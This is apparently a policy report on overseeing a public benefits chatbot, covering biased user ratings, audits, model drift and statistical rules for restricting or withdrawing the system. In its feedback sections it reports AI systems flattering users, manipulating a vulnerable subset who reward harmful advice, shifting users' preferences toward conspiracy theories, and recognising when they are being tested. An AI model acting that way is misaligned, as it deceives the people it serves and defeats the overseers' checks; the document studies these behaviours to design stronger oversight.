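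The researchers then used another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying, but learned to talk people out of booking instead. Mixing in safety examples also worked poorly when the model acted as a therapist. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour barely declined, though the model's scores on standard safety tests improved.

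In the therapy setting, when only 2% of the simulated users would reward bad advice, such as encouragement to take drugs, the model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else appropriate answers. An average approval rate would not reveal this. If the benefits assistant did the same, a random sample of 200 conversations would include about four with affected claimants, and the reviewer would still have to notice that something was wrong.

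These experiments used artificial users and situations that the researchers chose because they expected trouble. The same tendency appears in real products in a milder form. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live trial of three versions of a chatbot, each of which received at least a million prompts. The developers trained two of them to attract "Love" reactions. More training brought more reactions, but the most heavily trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, possibly because users leave "Love" reactions when they say goodbye.

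Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in their main sample. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs up more often than average.

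Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or accepted its value judgments in ways that went against their own values, and users often showed signs of regret in these conversations. This suggests that users give lower ratings for harm mainly once they have noticed it. The comparison is limited because an AI classifier picked out the conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

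### Is human feedback the main cause?

Two recent studies suggest that human feedback is only part of the explanation for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three sets of human preference data. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data from paid workers, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

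Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them may therefore matter more than any general human weakness for flattery. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, without further training.

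Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

An agency that never trained on ratings could therefore still end up with a flattering assistant. But the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, and the study did not test a company repeatedly retraining a product on its own users' reactions. The findings are also compatible with OpenAI's account, because a model can pick up a tendency to flatter early in training and a new reward signal can later remove whatever was restraining it.

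### When the system changes what people want

Ratings can be recent, honest and representative and still mislead, if the system has changed the preferences of the people who give them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this with a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and scores the experience at −100. After that he is a believer and scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total after n steps is

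−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

This is positive from the third step onwards, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings over three or more steps will convert him. Before the system started, Bob would have wanted it never to convert him.

Fresh feedback doesn't solve the problem, because if the developer asked Bob again each month and retrained the system on his answers, he would ask for more conspiracy theories each time. Using only his original preferences would lock him into them. The paper compares eight possible goals for such a system and finds that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. A policy is acceptable under the strictest goal only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that standard.

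The benefits assistant could shape what claimants expect. If it always gave short, confident answers, claimants might come to see caveats as a sign of incompetence. Their ratings would then favour short, confident answers because they had become used to that style from the assistant.

The paper defines influence by comparison with how people's preferences would have developed without the system. The agency could approximate this comparison by asking claimants who had never used the assistant to judge the same answers. If regular users were much more tolerant of missing caveats, the assistant might have changed their standards, or people who already disliked caveats might have been more likely to keep using it. Comparing users' judgments before and after their first few months of use would help separate the two explanations.

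### Making live feedback more reliable

An obvious precaution is to keep monitoring data apart from training data. Several of NIST's workshop attendees mentioned Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve their score on it. The agency could set aside the ratings of one claimant in ten and never train on them. It could then check whether the assistant had merely adapted to the other nine, but if all ten liked flattery, a more flattering assistant would raise the separate ratings too.

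Monitoring gives better protection when it uses a different kind of measure from training. If the agency trained the assistant on ratings, it could monitor the assistant with expert checks of accuracy. It would also need to avoid choosing between versions on the monitoring score alone. Trying 20 versions and keeping the one with the best score optimizes for that score, even if no training algorithm uses it. Strict separation has a drawback, since feedback held back for monitoring can't be used to improve the assistant.

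Asking people later can catch harm that they don't notice at first. The agency might ask claimants to rate an answer again after they receive their benefit decision. The regret that Sharma and colleagues found in some conversations supports this approach. But a later rating is safer as a check than as a training target. The paper with Bob's example points out that looking further ahead discourages clickbait, because users eventually lose trust in it, but also gives a system more time to benefit from changing their preferences.

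The agency should also ask people who have neither complained nor clicked. In the earlier example, 160 of 10,000 claimants left ratings and half of them were satisfied. Suppose the agency contacts a random sample of the other 9,840 and finds that 80.5% are satisfied. The overall estimate is

1.6% × 50% + 98.4% × 80.5% = 80%

which matches the true figure, while the ratings alone gave 50%. With 200 replies, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way. Some people will ignore this request as well, so the agency should publish the response rate and try harder to reach a few of those who didn't reply.

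People who have stopped using the assistant are harder to find. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes users who noticed the flattery and either stopped talking to the AI or limited it to practical tasks. When such users leave, the remaining ratings can look better. Sampling from the agency's list of claimants instead of the assistant's logs would include people who had left and people who had never tried it.

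Experts should review the complaints and some of the most highly rated conversations, where flattery and false reassurance are more likely to appear. They should judge the answers before seeing the ratings. AI judges can help cover more conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that these judges often missed the subtler manipulation. Someone also needs the authority to act on the experts' doubts, an authority that OpenAI's testers lacked. An external audit could check whether the operator reports its figures honestly.

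Even with a well-designed sample, changes in ratings over time can be hard to interpret. A fall in satisfaction may reflect rising standards, like those seen on Chatbot Arena. The people who respond can also change. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click to report them, so personal and emotional conversations make up more of the rated data. The agency could mistake that shift for a change in how claimants use the assistant.

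### Privacy and consent

Better evidence usually requires more personal data. Conversations about benefits can reveal a claimant's health, income or immigration status, or that they have a violent partner. Removing the name may not make them anonymous, since a rare illness and a small town could identify someone. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that contracts with business customers can also prevent sharing. The EU's requirement to collect performance data doesn't remove these limits.

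Some analysis is possible without anyone reading individual conversations. Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, in which AI models classify conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. This protects users' privacy but loses detail, and the summaries didn't always match the conversations behind them. Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single conversations, so they often couldn't tell whether someone had acted on what the AI told them.

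Monitoring conflicts most with privacy when outcomes are delayed. To find out whether an answer led to the right payment, the agency would have to link a conversation to a claimant's file. It could do this for a small random sample, with permission, and delete the link after recording the result. The team that trains the assistant would need only the result.

Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also have consequences that users don't expect. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which is why Sharma and colleagues could use them to study trends over a year. Before people click, the benefits agency should tell them whether it will store the conversation, for how long, and whether it will use the conversation for training. Agreeing to a check on the service is different from agreeing to help build the next model, so the agency should ask about each separately.

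Consent is only meaningful if people can refuse without losing anything. Someone who needs money for rent may agree to anything on the screen, so the assistant should work the same way for those who decline. But claimants with the most to hide or fear, such as people with uncertain immigration status, will probably decline more often, so a sample of those who agreed could miss the group the assistant serves worst. The agency could partly fill this gap by having testers try invented cases like these claimants' on the assistant and asking advice charities what problems their clients report.

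## Can periodic external audits replace continuous feedback?

Periodic audits can replace continuous feedback for properties that change slowly, such as who has the authority to switch a system off. They can also reveal faults that users cannot see. But if another company hosts the underlying model, an audit of the system's behaviour may be out of date within weeks. An audit also cannot show whether people still find the system acceptable unless the auditor looks at their current views.

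### The case for audits

An external auditor has less to lose from a bad result than the organisation that runs the system. New York City's technology office, for example, rated its chatbot more accurate than outside auditors did.

Auditors can also examine things that users never see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors of the leading AI companies secure access to the inside of models, training processes, governance records and staff. Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, an auditor with this access could have found that none of the company's required tests measured sycophancy.

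Some faults harm users who cannot detect them. If the benefits assistant treated disabled claimants worse than others, each claimant would see only her own result and have nothing to compare it with. An auditor can submit two invented claims that differ only in the disability and compare the results.

Auditing against a fixed standard makes results comparable from year to year, whereas approval can fall just because people expect more. A fixed standard also doesn't reward the system for telling claimants what they hope to hear. An audit of 500 stored conversations takes none of the claimants' time.

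Someone still has to choose the standard an audit applies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool produced false alarms more often for Black defendants. The developer replied that it met a different definition of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk for every group. The two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data, so the benefits agency would need to choose its definition of fairness before the audit.

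### A yearly audit required by law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers in the city to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. They must stop using the tool once its latest audit is more than a year old, whereas the EU AI Act sets no such time limit on monitoring results.

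The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different sex and racial groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could keep using a tool that scored 0.5 under this law, although the employer might face a discrimination claim under another.

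Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose 20 more people applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would be 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8.

The required measure can miss bias as well. For tools that score candidates, auditors report what share of each group scores above the median. A tool could place equal shares of men and women above the median and still put mostly men in the top ten, who might be the only people the employer interviews.

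Few employers seem to have published an audit. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and, by November 2024, had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The city kept no public collection, and some employers or auditors replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which would have left readers unable to compare the two and see whether a tool had become more biased.

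Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports a separate search in which students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website. The students found audit reports for 14 of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city and notices for 12, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tools fall under it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

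Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. An employer with a bad result could drop the tool or decide that the law does not cover it, so the published ratios may well be better than those of hiring tools in general.

Official checks were weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies. State auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

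Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the state auditors' recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a data analysis division. In a November note, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's AI strategy also emphasises enforcing existing laws. Enforcement may therefore improve, but the law still lets an employer rely on a test for a year, during which the tool may change.

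### Repeating an audit after a year

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit stays accurate by repeating one. Language models acted as a venture capital fund. Each model read a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, name and university varied. The names suggested six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same countries, such as the University of Sussex.

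Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. One run covered 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for 5,400 calls to a model.

By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the service that Facchini used for the audit. The fourth model, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, was still offered under the same name but showed a different pattern of bias.

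The table shows how much more money models gave to founders from elite universities. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Provider and model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
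| Google, Gemini 2.0, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek, V3.1, then V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, Large 2411, then Large 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

All 16 runs favoured elite universities. In October, Facchini also tried six pitches on six models, and the bias was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

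The form of the bias changed most at DeepSeek. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor did so 33 points more often. But among the founders who got money, the gap in the average amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported a big improvement. Mistral's increase is partly an effect of measuring the gap in Cohen's d, which rises when amounts vary less. The new model's amounts varied much less, while its gap in euros shrank slightly.

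### How strong is this evidence?

The result for GPT-4.1 is the most relevant to a yearly audit, because the model's name and the prompts stayed the same. A joint test of nine effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but none of the nine changes was significant on its own under the study's stricter test. The advantage for elite universities changed about ten times as much over the year as over the following five weeks. Three other effects changed no more than about twice as much over the year as over those five weeks, so their changes over the year may be ordinary variation.

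Other models were less steady. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias halved in five weeks, but it had also swung from 0.27 to 0.42 within a single run. An auditor could mistake such instability for a change by the provider. Repeating the test a few times during the first audit would show how much results vary when nothing has changed.

The study has a single author and covers one task, which is not a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. The 2025 responses carry no record of which model produced them, so the match with GPT-4.1 depends on the saved code. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the comparison combines a new model with a year's delay.

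How long an audit's findings stay valid probably depends on what it measured. As Facchini summarises it, a 2024 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the way GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled maths, code and sensitive questions changed greatly between March and June 2023. Nobody had disclosed when or how the models changed. But Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) found that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 responded in largely the same way in tests of 18 decision-making biases.

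### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a hosted model can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. A September audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash would then have described a model that customers could no longer reach by that name.

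The theory has four propositions:

1. If a whole class of models shares a property, the property persists when the provider changes the model.
2. Evidence about one model expires when that model changes, even if the property persists.
3. When a third party controls the model, neither the organisation using it nor the regulator can tell from the audit or the model's responses when the evidence has expired, and no provider is bound to announce it.
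4. The organisation therefore has to answer for a model it does not control, with evidence about a model it may no longer be using.

The first proposition has the clearest support, but only for a bias that Facchini chose partly because it was large and common to all the models. A rarer fault might disappear with the next version. The second is well supported for replacements but less so for GPT-4.1. Facchini tested the third by reading providers' documents. The fourth is an argument from the other three.

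If the first proposition holds, an auditor could test successive models from several providers and learn which biases to expect from the next one. The benefits agency would then know which biases to check for, but not whether the new model met a numerical limit such as an impact ratio of 0.8, because the size of a bias can change a lot even when its direction stays the same.

Organisations that run a model on their own computers avoid most of this problem, since they decide when the model changes. The benefits agency could do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. However, the agency's claimants, their questions and the benefit rules would still change.

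### How much warning do providers give?

Facchini examined 43 passages from the public documents of the five model providers and Together AI. These companies state notice periods of zero to six months for established models, all shorter than the year between annual audits.

| Company | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which will shut down on 14 January 2027 |
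| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Withdrew DeepSeek V3.1 on 14 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 will stay until at least September 2027 |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The stated notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and none of the standard contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

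Version drift is usually undated. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. Anthropic promises to keep its fixed versions the same, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. One author coded all the passages with help from a language model, so nobody has independently checked how consistent the coding is.

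### How long does a fault wait?

Suppose a fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two audits. On average, it will appear halfway through, so

average wait = time between audits / 2

This gives an average delay of six months for a yearly audit and about six weeks for a quarterly one. If the fault causes the benefits assistant to give 200 extra wrong answers a month, it will give an average of 1,200 extra wrong answers before a yearly audit and about 300 before a quarterly one.

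| Time between checks | Average wait | Extra wrong answers before the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1,200 |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 300 |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 100 |
| 1 week | 3 to 4 days | About 25 |

A fault that appears the day after a yearly audit waits almost the whole year. The figures also assume that the audit takes no time and always finds the fault. If each audit has a probability p of finding it, some faults have to wait for later rounds:

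average wait = time between audits × (1/p − 1/2)

If each audit has a 50% chance of detecting a problem, the average wait rises to 18 months for yearly audits and four and a half months for quarterly ones. That chance may be realistic for a chatbot that gives different answers to the same question, as New York's did.

Faults are probably more common after a change to the system than at other times, which is the argument for event-triggered re-audits, done after a change instead of on a fixed date. Suppose the agency has a yearly audit and also tests every known change before it reaches claimants. If those tests catch every fault caused by a known change, and such changes cause half of all faults, the average wait before a fault is found falls from six months to three. This arrangement would match quarterly audits only if known changes caused three quarters of all faults. The agency can raise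 that share by recording changes properly, but it can't test for version drift that nobody tells it about.

### Different schedules for different parts

Brundage and colleagues propose combining three kinds of check. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. New releases, serious incidents and other major changes would trigger a further review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, such as a model's responses and settings. Each finding would come with the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true.

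For the benefits assistant, an audit might conclude that 92% of answers are accurate "for this model version, these benefit rules and questions in English". If the agency switched models, that finding would lapse the same day, even if the audit was only a month old. A new benefit for carers might invalidate only the part about carers. EU certificates for some high-risk systems can last four or five years, with reassessment after a substantial modification. If auditors stated the assumptions behind their findings, it would be clearer which changes count as substantial.

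Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, reach similar conclusions about internal audits, in which a company's audit team reports directly to its board. They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because new attacks and new versions keep appearing. They expect findings about logging and access controls to last longer, and findings about who makes decisions to last longest. These are judgments, not measurements, but they agree with what Facchini found for models.

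They compare four schedules:

| Schedule | Freshness | Cost and burden | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Findings may be months out of date | Sustainable; the usual standard for high-risk areas | Governance and stable controls |
| Every 3 or 6 months | Better | Heavy demands on auditors and staff | Highest-risk areas, or after a serious incident |
| Ad hoc | Results in 6 to 8 weeks | Disrupts other work | Unexpected problems |
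| Continuous | Close to real time | Large investment at the start, then less work for staff | Controls that software can test |

Continuous auditing in the last row means automated checks that run all the time. For instance, the agency could send the assistant the same 200 questions every week and compare the answers with the official rules. This could reveal version drift that the provider never announced. Someone also has to check that the automated tests still work. Gomez and colleagues warn of an "infinite regress" in which each layer of checking needs another.

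An ad hoc review that takes six to eight weeks barely fits within the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives, and is too long for the two to three weeks that Together AI gives. An agency using Together AI would need to prepare its tests in advance or have a second provider to switch to.

Event triggers also need a precise definition. Kwon and Casper point out that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI require quarterly summaries of how companies use their models internally, but don't define which changes require an earlier update. Facchini suggests treating any deprecation notice, redirect or changed model identifier as a trigger for a new audit. Those events are easy to observe, but the list would be incomplete, since Claude's results in the venture-capital test changed while the identifier in its responses stayed the same.

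### Cost, access and independence

Frequent audits are difficult because few specialists can test advanced models, and every extra round takes time that staff could spend fixing problems. But only some of the work needs a specialist each time. One of Facchini's October runs, with 5,400 calls to Claude, took just over an hour. Once an expert has designed such a test, the agency can repeat it quickly after every change and call the expert back if the result differs.

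Companies also have good reasons to limit auditors' access. An auditor who can copy a model creates a new way for someone to steal it, and conversation logs contain personal information. But less access makes an audit's conclusions weaker. Gomez and colleagues explain that an auditor who sees only written procedures can judge whether the controls are well designed, but not whether staff follow them. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had documented its risks and procedures but had not fixed known weaknesses.

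Developers can give auditors partial access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, inspect the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR, another testing organisation, reviewed an Anthropic risk report using written answers, interviews and a checklist, and judged where the evidence was strong or limited. The benefits agency would find this harder because it can't give an auditor access to its supplier's model. The auditor could test the finished assistant and inspect the agency's records, and should say plainly what it couldn't check.

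Independence is also difficult when the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants next year's contract may hesitate to publish a damaging result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. They also want a separate body to oversee the auditors, as the US has for financial audits, and urge research into other ways of paying auditors. A public benefits agency could avoid some of this conflict of interest by using the national audit office, if it had the technical skills.

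Advance notice also weakens audits. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars performed well in emissions tests and much worse on the road. An AI provider could likewise tune its system to an audit it expected, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Unannounced dates and new questions would help. Real conversations are harder to prepare for, so auditors should include a random sample of them.

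### Can an audit detect preference drift?

Like a correction to old feedback, an audit that uses no new human judgments can't detect preference drift. If the assistant's answers and the auditor's written standard stay the same, the score will too, no matter how often the auditor repeats the test or what claimants now think.

An auditor can discover that the preference data may be stale. For example, the records may show that the agency collected its comparisons two years ago, from a different group of claimants and about a model it has since replaced. This is a good reason to collect new judgments, but it doesn't show whether or how people's views have changed.

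An auditor may find some evidence of a change in complaints and recent conversations, but these are live feedback and have all its gaps.

The auditor could also ask a random sample of claimants each year to judge a fixed set of saved answers. This would make the audit much more informative, but still slow. If claimants' standards rose as fast as those of Chatbot Arena's voters, the survey's rejection rate would be about 10 points out of date after six months.

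### What an audit can cover

The right schedule depends on what the agency wants to know.

| Property | Is a yearly audit enough? | What makes the finding expire |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the system, and whether staff follow procedures | Usually | Reorganisation, loss of key staff, a serious incident |
| Whether the agency reports its own figures honestly | Usually, with occasional unannounced checks | A new way of measuring or counting |
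| Security, logging and access controls | Only with automated checks in between | A change to the software or infrastructure |
| Accuracy of answers | No | A new model, a new benefit rule or new kinds of question |
| Bias between groups | It can show where to look, but the size needs regular testing | A new model or a change in who uses the system |
| Whether claimants find the answers clear and acceptable | No | A change in claimants, their expectations or the answers |

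An audit and continuous feedback can also make each other more useful. The auditor can use a rise in complaints about one benefit to decide which conversations to read first, and can check whether the agency has left unhappy claimants out of its survey.

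## How could a rule for continuing or withdrawing a system be set?

The benefits agency could keep its assistant running for as long as recent checks show that few answers are wrong and no serious incident remains unresolved. Missing or outdated evidence would count against the assistant, and most failures would lead to restriction or repair before full withdrawal. Rao and colleagues report that attendees at NIST's workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger action, and that one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The agency would have to choose its own limits, so the numbers below are illustrative.

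### Choosing the evidence and its maximum age

The main measure should be the share of answers that experts find wrong when they check a random sample of real conversations against the official rules. Thumbs ratings would be cheaper, but few claimants leave them, and an assistant can raise them by flattering claimants. The agency also needs reports of serious incidents and claimants' views on whether the answers are clear and acceptable.

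These three kinds of evidence should have different consequences. A rise in wrong answers can justify switching the assistant off, whereas a fall in satisfaction usually calls for better explanations.

Suppose experts check 1,000 answers a month. The agency may rely only on results from the past 30 days, and a new language model or benefit rule immediately voids the results it affects. The agency therefore has to test a new version before claimants see it.

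### How many answers to check

Suppose 10% of answers were wrong at launch, and this is the most the agency will accept. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the agency needs this many checked answers in each of the two periods it compares:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old share of wrong answers and p₂ the new one. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% requires about 3,800 answers in each period, a rise to 15% about 680, and a rise to 20% about 200. With 1,000 answers a month, the agency would probably notice a rise to 15% within a month but could easily miss a rise to 12%.

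A rule that acted only on proof of a rise in errors would reward the agency for checking very few answers. The agency should therefore also have to show that the assistant is good enough. If experts find 10% of 1,000 answers wrong, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true figure is probably no higher than 12%. If they find 10% of 100 answers wrong, the true figure could be 16%. If the rule required the top of this range to stay below 15%, the assistant would pass with the larger sample but fail with the smaller one.

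### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

If the agency ran an independent test every month with a 5% risk of a false alarm, its risk of at least one in a year would be

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

It could divide the 5% between the twelve tests, leaving each with a risk of about 0.4%. But detecting a rise to 12% would then take about 6,700 answers in each period instead of 3,800.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks at accumulating data. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes an "anytime-valid" alarm as one whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often the operator looks. The agency could build a simple one from a running tally that starts at 1:

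- for each wrong answer, multiply the tally by 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2
- for each correct answer, multiply it by 0.88 / 0.90 = 0.978

If 10% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.978 = 1, so the tally does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The agency can therefore check the tally after every answer and still keep its total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

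A single tally can be slow to detect a late change, as can the test by Zhang and colleagues. After six months with 10% of answers wrong, the tally would typically have fallen to a tiny fraction of 1 and would have to climb back from there. The agency could start a new tally each month, keep the old ones running and raise the alarm level to 240. Each tally would then have at most a 1 in 240 chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm from one year's twelve tallies would be at most 5%.

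| True share of wrong answers | Average number checked before one tally reaches 20 | Average number checked before a new monthly tally reaches 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | About 1,500 | About 2,700 |
| 15% | About 370 | About 680 |
| 20% | About 170 | About 300 |

At 1,000 answers a month, the monthly tallies would detect a jump to 20% in about nine days and a rise to 12% in under three months. These figures assume the rise happens when the tally starts.

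Changing the model complicates the guarantee. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* says that earlier sequential monitors cover only one fixed model, and develops a test for document-search systems that stays valid when the operator replaces components. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet used anytime-valid methods to judge whether an organisation has enough evidence to govern a system. It also warns against costly responses to harmless changes. The tally avoids most of these responses because it counts wrong answers, so a change in what claimants ask affects the count only if the change leads to more errors.

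### Why rare harms need incident reports

Suppose one answer in 10,000 leads a claimant to miss a deadline and lose their home. A monthly sample of 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including such an answer. If these answers became twice as common, the share of wrong answers would rise by 0.01 percentage points.

A sample in which experts find no cases provides little reassurance either, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of answers checked. For 1,000 answers, this is 0.3%, or 300 cases a month if the assistant answers 100,000 questions a month.

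The agency should therefore respond to a single confirmed case without waiting for an average to change. It should also look for cases, because a claimant may not connect an eviction with something a chatbot told them months earlier. Advice charities and officials who handle appeals could flag cases where someone relied on the assistant.

### Why a limit on dissatisfaction fails

A simple rule might withdraw the assistant if claimants rate more than 25% of its answers unacceptable. Suppose the share starts at 17.1% and rises by 1.71 points a month, as the "both are bad" votes did for unchanged models on Chatbot Arena. The assistant would cross the limit after

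(25 − 17.1) / 1.71 = 4.6 months

even if its answers were exactly as good as before. Raising the limit to 40% would delay this by almost nine months, but the assistant could then get much worse soon after launch without crossing it.

Comparing current answers with saved ones avoids this problem, because stricter standards affect the ratings of both. The agency could ask claimants which of two answers to a question is better, or ask whether each is acceptable and set a limit on the difference between the rejection rates. To detect a gap of 5 percentage points, such as 25% against 20%, the agency would need about 1,100 ratings of each set of answers.

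Neither method shows whether the answers are good enough. If both explanations of housing support leave out the same exception, reviewers may rate them equal every month while claimants lose money. Both methods would also hide a justified rise in standards.

Replacing the saved answers too often can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose that each year the rejection rate rises 3 points more than changes in standards alone would explain, and the agency adopts last year's answers as its new reference. The assistant would never exceed a 5-point limit, but after four years it would be 12 points worse. The agency should keep some of the original answers for as long as they remain correct under the benefit rules.

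Claimants' ratings should therefore lead to a review and a published plan for improvement. The decision on whether the assistant may stay in use should depend on the experts' checks and the incident reports.

### Who decides, and what follows a breach

| Finding | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A tally reaches the alarm level | Investigate within five working days and identify the topics at fault | An official outside the team that runs the assistant |
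| Results are over 30 days old, or do not show that fewer than 15% of answers are wrong | Restrict the assistant to general information until new results are in | Nobody; the restriction is automatic |
| Someone confirms a serious incident | Block the topic the same day | Any duty manager or senior adviser |
| The fault began with an update | Roll back to an earlier version that passes a test on current questions | The outside official |
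| Two repairs fail, or no earlier version passes | Withdraw the assistant and refer claimants to other services | The outside official, with published reasons |

Many people should be able to restrict the assistant, but only the outside official should be able to lift a restriction. Restarting it by mistake exposes claimants to the fault again, which is worse than the day or two of inconvenience caused by mistakenly blocking one topic. The official should not lose money or status when the assistant is off.

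The automatic restriction matters most when nothing seems wrong, because that is when the agency may be tempted to postpone its checks. M-25-21 has a similar stop clause but sets no maximum age for monitoring results.

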